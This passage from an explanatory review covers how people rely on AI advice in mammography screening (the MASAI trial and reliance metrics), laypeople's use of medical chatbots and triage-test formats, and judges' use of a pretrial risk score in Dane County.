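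The weight is the same whether or not the woman turns out to have cancer, so it can't show whether the radiologist was right to move toward the AI's suggestion. Average weights can also mislead, because someone who adopts half the suggestions completely and ignores the other half has the same average, 0.5, as someone who always moves halfway. Only the first person could be telling good advice from bad, since the second treats all of it alike.

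### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that deal with this problem. The reader gives an initial answer, sees the AI's answer and then decides again. The evaluator sets aside the cases where the two agreed at the start and calculates

relative AI reliance = wrong initial answers corrected ÷ cases where the reader was wrong and the AI right

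relative self-reliance = right initial answers kept ÷ cases where the reader was right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a radiologist decides for 100 women whether to recall them for more tests. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she corrects 14 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%. In 10 cases she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. Rejecting six correct suggestions is under-reliance, and accepting six wrong ones is over-reliance.

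In the other 70 cases, she and the AI initially gave the same answer, which was right in 65 and wrong in 5. Her final answers matched the AI's in 70 + 14 + 6 = 90 cases. The table compares her (radiologist A) with two colleagues who gave the same initial answers.

| Radiologist | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 90% | 83% |
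| B | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | 90% | 95% |
| C | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% | 90% | 75% |

All three radiologists agree with the AI in 90% of cases, even though B rejects all of its bad advice and C rejects none of it. Most of that agreement comes from the 70 cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start, and accepting a bad suggestion raises the agreement rate as much as accepting a good one. Counting changes of mind doesn't distinguish the radiologists either, because each switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements.

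Before seeing the advice, each of the three was right in 75% of cases, and the AI alone was right in 85%. The AI raised A's accuracy from 75% to 83%, but she would have done better by copying it every time. An evaluator who knew only her accuracy would see the improvement but miss that she usually gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, two used a scheme that labels every combination of initial answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental, and ten used an older approach that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. In the example, the older approach includes the five cases where A and the AI independently made the same mistake, which puts her over-reliance at 11 ÷ 15 = 73%. Without those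 cases, it is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%. Readers comparing rates across studies therefore need to check how over-reliance was defined in each.

Thirteen of the experiments reported over-reliance as a separate measure and only eight reported under-reliance, so there is less evidence about people who reject good advice. Twenty asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, which is necessary for calculating the paired rates. Answering first can change behaviour, because people who have committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically. In many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start, as it was for the radiologists in the 2023 experiment. Most of these measures also assume that each case has one right answer, so they are hard to apply to AI that drafts a radiology report.

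### How AI sorted mammograms in the Swedish trial

None of these measures show whether patients are better off. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's method and reports on the first 80,000 women. Only 0.2% of those invited to take part at their appointment opted out. After staff took a woman's images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave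 each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

The radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the images without these marks. They were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

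The scores separated the examinations sharply, as the results for the AI group among those first 80,000 women show.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The AI group required 44.3% fewer readings than the control group (46,345 versus 83,231) because so few of its examinations needed a second radiologist. These totals include readings at the meetings where radiologists discuss difficult cases. The researchers did not time the work, but they estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, the difference would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

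*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women across the full trial, compared with 5.0 in the control group. That is about 29% more, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. False alarms did not become more common, as 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result in both groups.

Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Denmark, and that in Germany it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so these gains are weaker evidence than results from a randomised trial.

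### Why interval cancers matter more than detections

Detecting more cancers helps women if the additional cancers would have harmed them, but some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery or other treatment that does not benefit the woman. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 22 more in situ cancers than the control group and 19 more invasive ones. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and low-grade ones may never spread.

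*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. The finding is encouraging, but some of these tumours might never have caused harm, or might have been caught in time at the next screening.

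The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their number falls only if screening catches cancers that would soon have become apparent, so finding more harmless tumours cannot reduce it.

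Counting interval cancers takes much longer than counting detections, because researchers must follow every woman for about two years. It also requires many more women, since fewer than two in 1,000 develop an interval cancer. Radiologists could not have caught all of these cancers at screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* re-examined the earlier three-dimensional mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. In 41% of cases, the reviewers saw no sign of cancer even though they knew that one had appeared later.

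*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers did not test whether chance could explain these differences.

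### How to read the non-inferiority result

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success as an interval-cancer rate with AI at most 20% higher than the control group's. The researchers chose this margin because they were willing to weigh some additional interval cancers against the reduction in workload. The trial met its target because the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 1.18, below the limit of 1.20.

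The control group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. At that rate, the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000 with AI. The margin would have allowed 35 more. Statistics can't determine whether 35 more would be acceptable in exchange for halving the reading work, and a patient might choose a smaller margin than a hospital short of radiologists.

The result is good evidence that AI did not cause a large increase in interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduced them. The confidence interval includes 1, so the 12% difference could be due to chance. Under the registration, the researchers could call the AI procedure superior only if the reduction was both statistically and clinically significant.

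Meeting the target was harder than the word "non-inferior" might suggest. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. With so few, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.35 times the measured ratio:

e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ 82 + 1 ÷ 93)) ≈ 1.35.

The trial met its target because the AI group had somewhat fewer interval cancers. If the two groups had had identical rates, the confidence interval would have extended to about 1.35 and the trial would have missed its target.

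Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. In screening,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity in the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the higher detection rate alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. Most of the improvement comes from the additional detections, and overdiagnosed cancers would raise sensitivity as much as dangerous ones.

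Per 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers than those without it, and the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The next screening might have found many of the other extra cancers anyway. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers than usual at that screening, which Lång and colleagues planned to check. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, so AI's effect on survival in the trial remains unknown.

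The trial also tested a whole procedure, so comparing its two groups can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of replacing the second radiologist. That replacement might have caused some missed cancers that the marks then made up for. A hospital that added AI and kept both radiologists might get different results. Because a single centre did all the reading, results might also differ at hospitals with different equipment or less experienced staff. The improvement in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

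### What the model's own test results had predicted

The AI sorted examinations in the MASAI trial about as well as it had sorted stored images. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, it gave that score to 208 of 244 such cancers (85%).

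The earlier results were a worse guide to interval cancers. The trial measured a 12% reduction in these cancers, which may be due to chance. A buyer might have expected AI to prevent nearly half of them, because the same version had given 45.0% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer a score of 10. But a high score prevents a missed cancer only if a radiologist then finds the tumour. In the study of 46 interval cancers, the AI marked the right place in 35% of cases and the wrong place in 24%.

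A newer version of Transpara gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The update may do little for women with interval cancers, because it improves detection of cancers that radiologists already find.

Test results also vary between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines studies of AI working alone and reports an average AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen examination with cancer above one without it. The review estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Even a model with a good AUC can start flagging too many or too few women when the images change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found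 more cancers than the first human reader on stored British mammograms. It also reports that the system's threshold needed adjusting when 12 sites ran it on new cases.

### Why the experiment and the trial can both be right

The AI in the experiment gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 test mammograms (30%), a much higher error rate than a screening system is likely to have. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled studies of real screening images and found that, at the strictest threshold it examined, AI raised a false alarm in about 11% of examinations and missed a cancer in 0.12%, or about one in 830. Because missed cancers are so rare, radiologists may respond badly to the AI's misses without much effect on overall results.

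For a rough estimate of the net effect, suppose an AI system marks 87 of every 100 cancers and misses 13. If readers' sensitivity on the 13 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking study, they miss about four more cancers. A five-point rise in their sensitivity on the 87 marked cancers would offset that loss. A trial that counts all cancers measures the net effect of such gains and losses, while an experiment with many planted AI errors measures the losses.

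In the experiment, radiologists saw a suggested conclusion with each image, whereas in MASAI they saw a risk score and looked at the images before any marks appeared. In MASAI, a second radiologist also read the examinations that contained most of the cancers, and radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting. Most of the MASAI radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone.

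The trial's designers wanted the scores to influence radiologists, expecting low scores to make them less likely to recall healthy women and high scores to make them search more carefully. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, since about one in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that the radiologists could find. Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false alarms that the AI did not seem to bias radiologists in a harmful way. That rate is weak evidence about the effect of low scores, and the later count of interval cancers is a better test, because a radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers without raising any false alarms.

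Ordinary double reading can also mislead radiologists, because in this part of Sweden the second radiologist sees the first one's decision. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. The trial may therefore have replaced one source of misleading advice with another that was less often wrong.

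Incentives may also explain part of the difference. A mistake in the experiment harmed nobody, whereas a radiologist in the screening programme is responsible for a real patient. Thomas Dratsch said in an article by the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions. A heavy caseload could increase this bias by leading radiologists to accept a low score after a quick look. Neither study tested these explanations.

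MASAI did not record what the radiologists would have decided about the same women without AI, so nobody can calculate their relative AI reliance or self-reliance. Radiologists could have a habit of following the AI when it is wrong even if their average results are good. That habit would become more dangerous if a software update or new X-ray equipment made the AI less accurate. A hospital could check for it by occasionally giving its radiologists old cases that the AI is known to get wrong.

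### Could radiologists lose skill by using AI?

Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI more once studies have shown it to be safe. If they practise less on their own, they may also get worse at reading mammograms without it.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Sánchez found only one study that measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI routinely. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

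Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the patients may have differed between the two periods, perhaps because of the season. The doctors may also have paid less attention on days without AI while remaining just as capable. The study justifies monitoring unaided performance, but it is too weak to establish that AI caused a lasting loss of skill.

This problem could also have distorted MASAI's results, because the same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI procedure would have looked better than it was. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the same as the programme's usual rate before the trial. This suggests that their unaided reading did not decline much over the 20 months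 of enrolment. However, they were still reading without AI in about half their sessions, and radiologists in a hospital that used AI for every mammogram would not get that practice.

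## Members of the public seeking medical advice from chatbots

Most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms lack the medical training to check its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much three large language models (LLMs) helped such people. Given a full description of a patient, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose.

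*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Among those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### How the experiment worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers combined the four lists into a marking key.

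Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

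The scenarios addressed participants as if they were the patient and included irrelevant details, such as the patient's job, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. Participants then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers accepted an answer if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, and did not penalize wrong conditions.

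### Where the right conditions went missing

The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the figure fell by 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third. The marking rule may explain part of the total drop, because a longer list is more likely to contain a match. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when they worked alone.

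The comparison with the control group is more reliable because it compares people who were randomly assigned to get a chatbot or not. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

### Choosing where to go for care

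A patient who goes to the right place for care does not need to know the name of their condition. Even on their own, the models were much worse at choosing where to go than at naming conditions. GPT-4o chose the doctors' preferred course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, for an average of 56.3%. Participants with a chatbot chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

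The model-level score of 94.9% was therefore misleading. It came from a test without users, and it measured how well the models named conditions, not how well they chose where to seek care, which is the decision that affects a patient's health. A developer could have found the second problem without recruiting participants, by asking the models to choose a course of action.

Testing the models without users would still have been misleading about which one to offer the public. On its own, GPT-4o was 16 points better than Llama 3 at choosing care, but neither model's users did detectably better than the control group.

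In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". That is true of naming conditions, but the study found no difference in the choice of care. With 600 responses in each group and about 43% of them correct, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ÷ 600) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points.

A chatbot could have improved or worsened people's choices by a few points without the study detecting it. Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Their approval, like that of the developers in METR's first trial, was poor evidence of how much the tool had helped.

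### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors ask about such things because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

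A single detail could change the advice. Two participants described to GPT-4o a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, which points to bleeding around the brain, and received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, a model suggested that someone in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

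These failures explain why relevant conditions appeared less often in conversations than when the models were given the whole scenario. Participants then missed more of the relevant conditions when they decided which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. The share was 38.7% for the conditions in participants' final answers, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well.

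Two participants seem to have judged the advice by how it was expressed; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped better, including one who redirected the conversation after Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and reached the right answer. No participant gave an answer before chatting, so separate rates of reliance on right and wrong advice can't be calculated from the data.

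### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Recruiting 1,298 people takes much longer than running a benchmark, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests could have predicted their results. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across models and scenarios, the exam scores had little relation to the users' results.

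Some of that weakness may be noise from the small number of questions, which can hide a real relationship. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, so one more correct answer would raise that score by 17 points. But a longer exam would not solve the main problem, which is that exam questions supply the important facts and a short list of possible answers, so they do not test whether a model can get those facts from a patient or make its advice clear.

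In the second test, GPT-4o played the patients. It read a scenario and consulted one of the three models, under instructions to behave like someone without medical knowledge. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%. Both figures are well above those for people.

If people always scored 20 points lower than simulated patients, a developer could predict people's scores by subtracting 20 from the simulated ones. To test whether such a correction would work, the researchers fitted a line to the scores from the ten scenarios for each model. The slope is the average number of points by which people's scores rose for each additional point simulated patients scored. A slope of 1 would mean a constant gap, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated patients' scores did not predict which scenarios people found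 hard.

| Model consulted | Slope for choice of care | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

If simulated patients using GPT-4o choose the right care 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, the fitted line predicts a difference of about 10 points for people, with a range of 2 to 17 given the uncertainty in the slope. For naming conditions, the predicted difference is almost zero. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not safely use these simulations to find the scenarios in which people need the most help.

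The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did, whereas people given the same scenario made different choices. A simulation like this could miss a dangerous misunderstanding that affects one user in five.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests why simulated users do better. It compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when an interaction went wrong and often rated the results more favourably. In a medical conversation, a chatbot doesn't need to ask about symptoms if the patient volunteers them all. The study still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models, provided that researchers use people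 to check claims about real users.

### Do the results still apply?

The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill. They were paid £2.25 and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. But a real patient may be frightened or in pain, and has to notice the symptoms that participants could read off a page, so it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups, because the control group had the same incentives. The scenarios covered common conditions, and chatbots might be more useful for rare ones that people don't recognize.

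A more serious objection is that the models are old, and newer ones may choose the right level of care more often when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. These questions differ from the ten scenarios, so the scores don't measure progress since 2024, and they don't show what users would have done with the advice. A control group would also be different today, because few search engines included AI-written summaries in their results in 2024, and someone who searches for symptoms now may be reading a model's answer.

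As of early December 2026, no published replication appears to have given real patients a 2026 model and measured which care they chose. A Chinese trial with a similar design compared people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. No results seem to have appeared. The trial also recorded what participants thought before they got any help, according to Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, so it could show whether people gave up correct answers after bad advice.

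Google researchers tested whether a chatbot diagnoses people's own symptoms more accurately when it asks for information they might leave out (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*). They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, using either set questions or ones the model chose. The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants later said they had received from a clinician. The four versions that asked for more information were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones that doctors learn.

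That is good evidence that chatbots can get more of the relevant facts by asking for them. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses and did not measure whether users understood them or went to the right place for care. It also had to leave out participants who reported no diagnosis, and the version that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by 2026.

Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. In first sessions only, clinicians rated 66.7% of the preparation comprehensive, compared with 49.4% in the control group. Its users were already planning a visit, so the study provides little evidence about people still deciding whether to see a doctor.

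Without special instructions, models from 2026 still often give advice before they have the facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) scripted four patients who begin with vague messages and reveal more later. One thinks their vomiting might be food poisoning, and later mentions diabetes and a missed insulin injection. Across three models, nine of the 12 first replies included advice on self-care at home. None of the models initially asked the vomiting patient about chronic illnesses or regular medicines.

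An instruction to ask the most urgent questions first reduced the number of such replies from nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The researchers ran each combination once and present the work as a demonstration, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### How the answer format changed a triage score

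In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, had measured the chatbot's performance or the effect of the test's format. OpenAI launched the service on 7 January. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 responses to written cases, collected within four days of the launch. The chatbot had to answer each case with one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now.

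ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency (under-triage) in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), selecting C instead of D. It chose too high a level in 64.8% of responses to cases that people could safely manage at home.

The 64 emergency responses came from only four case descriptions. Two were of an asthma attack and two were of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each condition appeared once with test results and once without, and the researchers repeated every description with 16 variations, such as a different race or a friend's reassurance. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%). In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other well-known emergencies, it did so in none of 128 responses. The overall under-triage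 rate of 51.6% therefore doesn't estimate how many emergencies the chatbot would miss in use.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected to the form of the test. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In their first study, five other models answering 17 new cases were right 63.6% of the time under these rules and 70.1% when they replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them. For the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 letter answers and in all 25 free-text answers.

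An early version of the reply contained only this study, and its title named the evaluation format, "not model capability", as the cause. The latest version adds a second study that partly contradicts that explanation. In the second study, six models answered the 60 original case descriptions in four formats, and two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
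|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the most natural format produced the lowest accuracy and the most under-triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction improves triage does not hold in general.

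The marking contributed to the under-triage recorded for free-text answers to the ketoacidosis case without test results. The models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scale has no letter for such advice. The judges were told to mark the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded a C, which counted as under-triage. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

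The marking key is also open to dispute. A physician on the team gave an opinion on 15 of the most contested answers, and the physician's own choice fell within the range the key accepted in only six. This was one doctor's view of a small sample chosen for its difficulty.

The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health triages correctly. It used other models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia. Each format also produced new answers, so the study can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges marked it. In every format, most of the models' answers under-triaged the asthma case without test results, as ChatGPT Health had done. The reply also did not retest Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that a banner with a crisis helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts.

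The format's effect differs between models, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested the same cases, written in the patient's style, on three smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect. Free text raised one model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered that of a larger model from the same family by 10. While the models processed the description, information about whether the case was an emergency was equally easy to find inside them in both formats, but it was harder to find when they picked a letter. This suggests the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer.

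Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the model may ask questions and receives scripted replies before it recommends anything. This test would be fairer to a chatbot that says "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high", but it would not show whether patients follow the advice. Someone with ketoacidosis and no way to test for ketones has to read as far as the "if" clause and realize that it applies to them. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants often failed at a similar task when a chatbot gave them good and bad suggestions together.

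## Judges setting bail with and without a risk score

A risk score comes with a recommendation on whether an arrested person should have to post cash bail, which the judge can follow or not. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave judges this recommendation in randomly chosen cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the trial to compare decisions made by judges alone, by judges with the recommendation, and by the algorithm alone. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation more often when they saw it, but were not measurably better. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

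### How the trial worked

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which consists of three scores. One rates the risk that someone will miss a court date and another the risk that they will commit a new crime, both from 1 to 6. The third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. The inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, and do not include race or sex. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the scores into a recommendation. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also helped fund the research on it.

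In Dane County the recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. People given cash bail can stay out of jail if they pay it, and people given a signature bond may still be held, for example because immigration officials want them detained.

Court staff calculated the PSA risk score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that only the clerk who assigned the numbers could see which were coming next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group. In both groups, judges read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family.

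Enrolment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The analyses so far cover 1,891 first arrests, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used about 40% of the enrolled cases. They present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

Tests of the scores alone had been moderately encouraging. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

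### More agreement, but the same number of signature bonds

Because staff calculated the PSA even when the judge did not see it, the researchers could measure agreement in both groups.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
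| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But judges gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, so the PSA did not make them more lenient or harsher overall.

As with the radiologists, more agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions. The change in accuracy could be anywhere from a gain of 5.6 points, if the PSA was right in all the additional matches, to a loss of 5.6 points, if it was wrong in all of them.

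### Outcomes that bail hides

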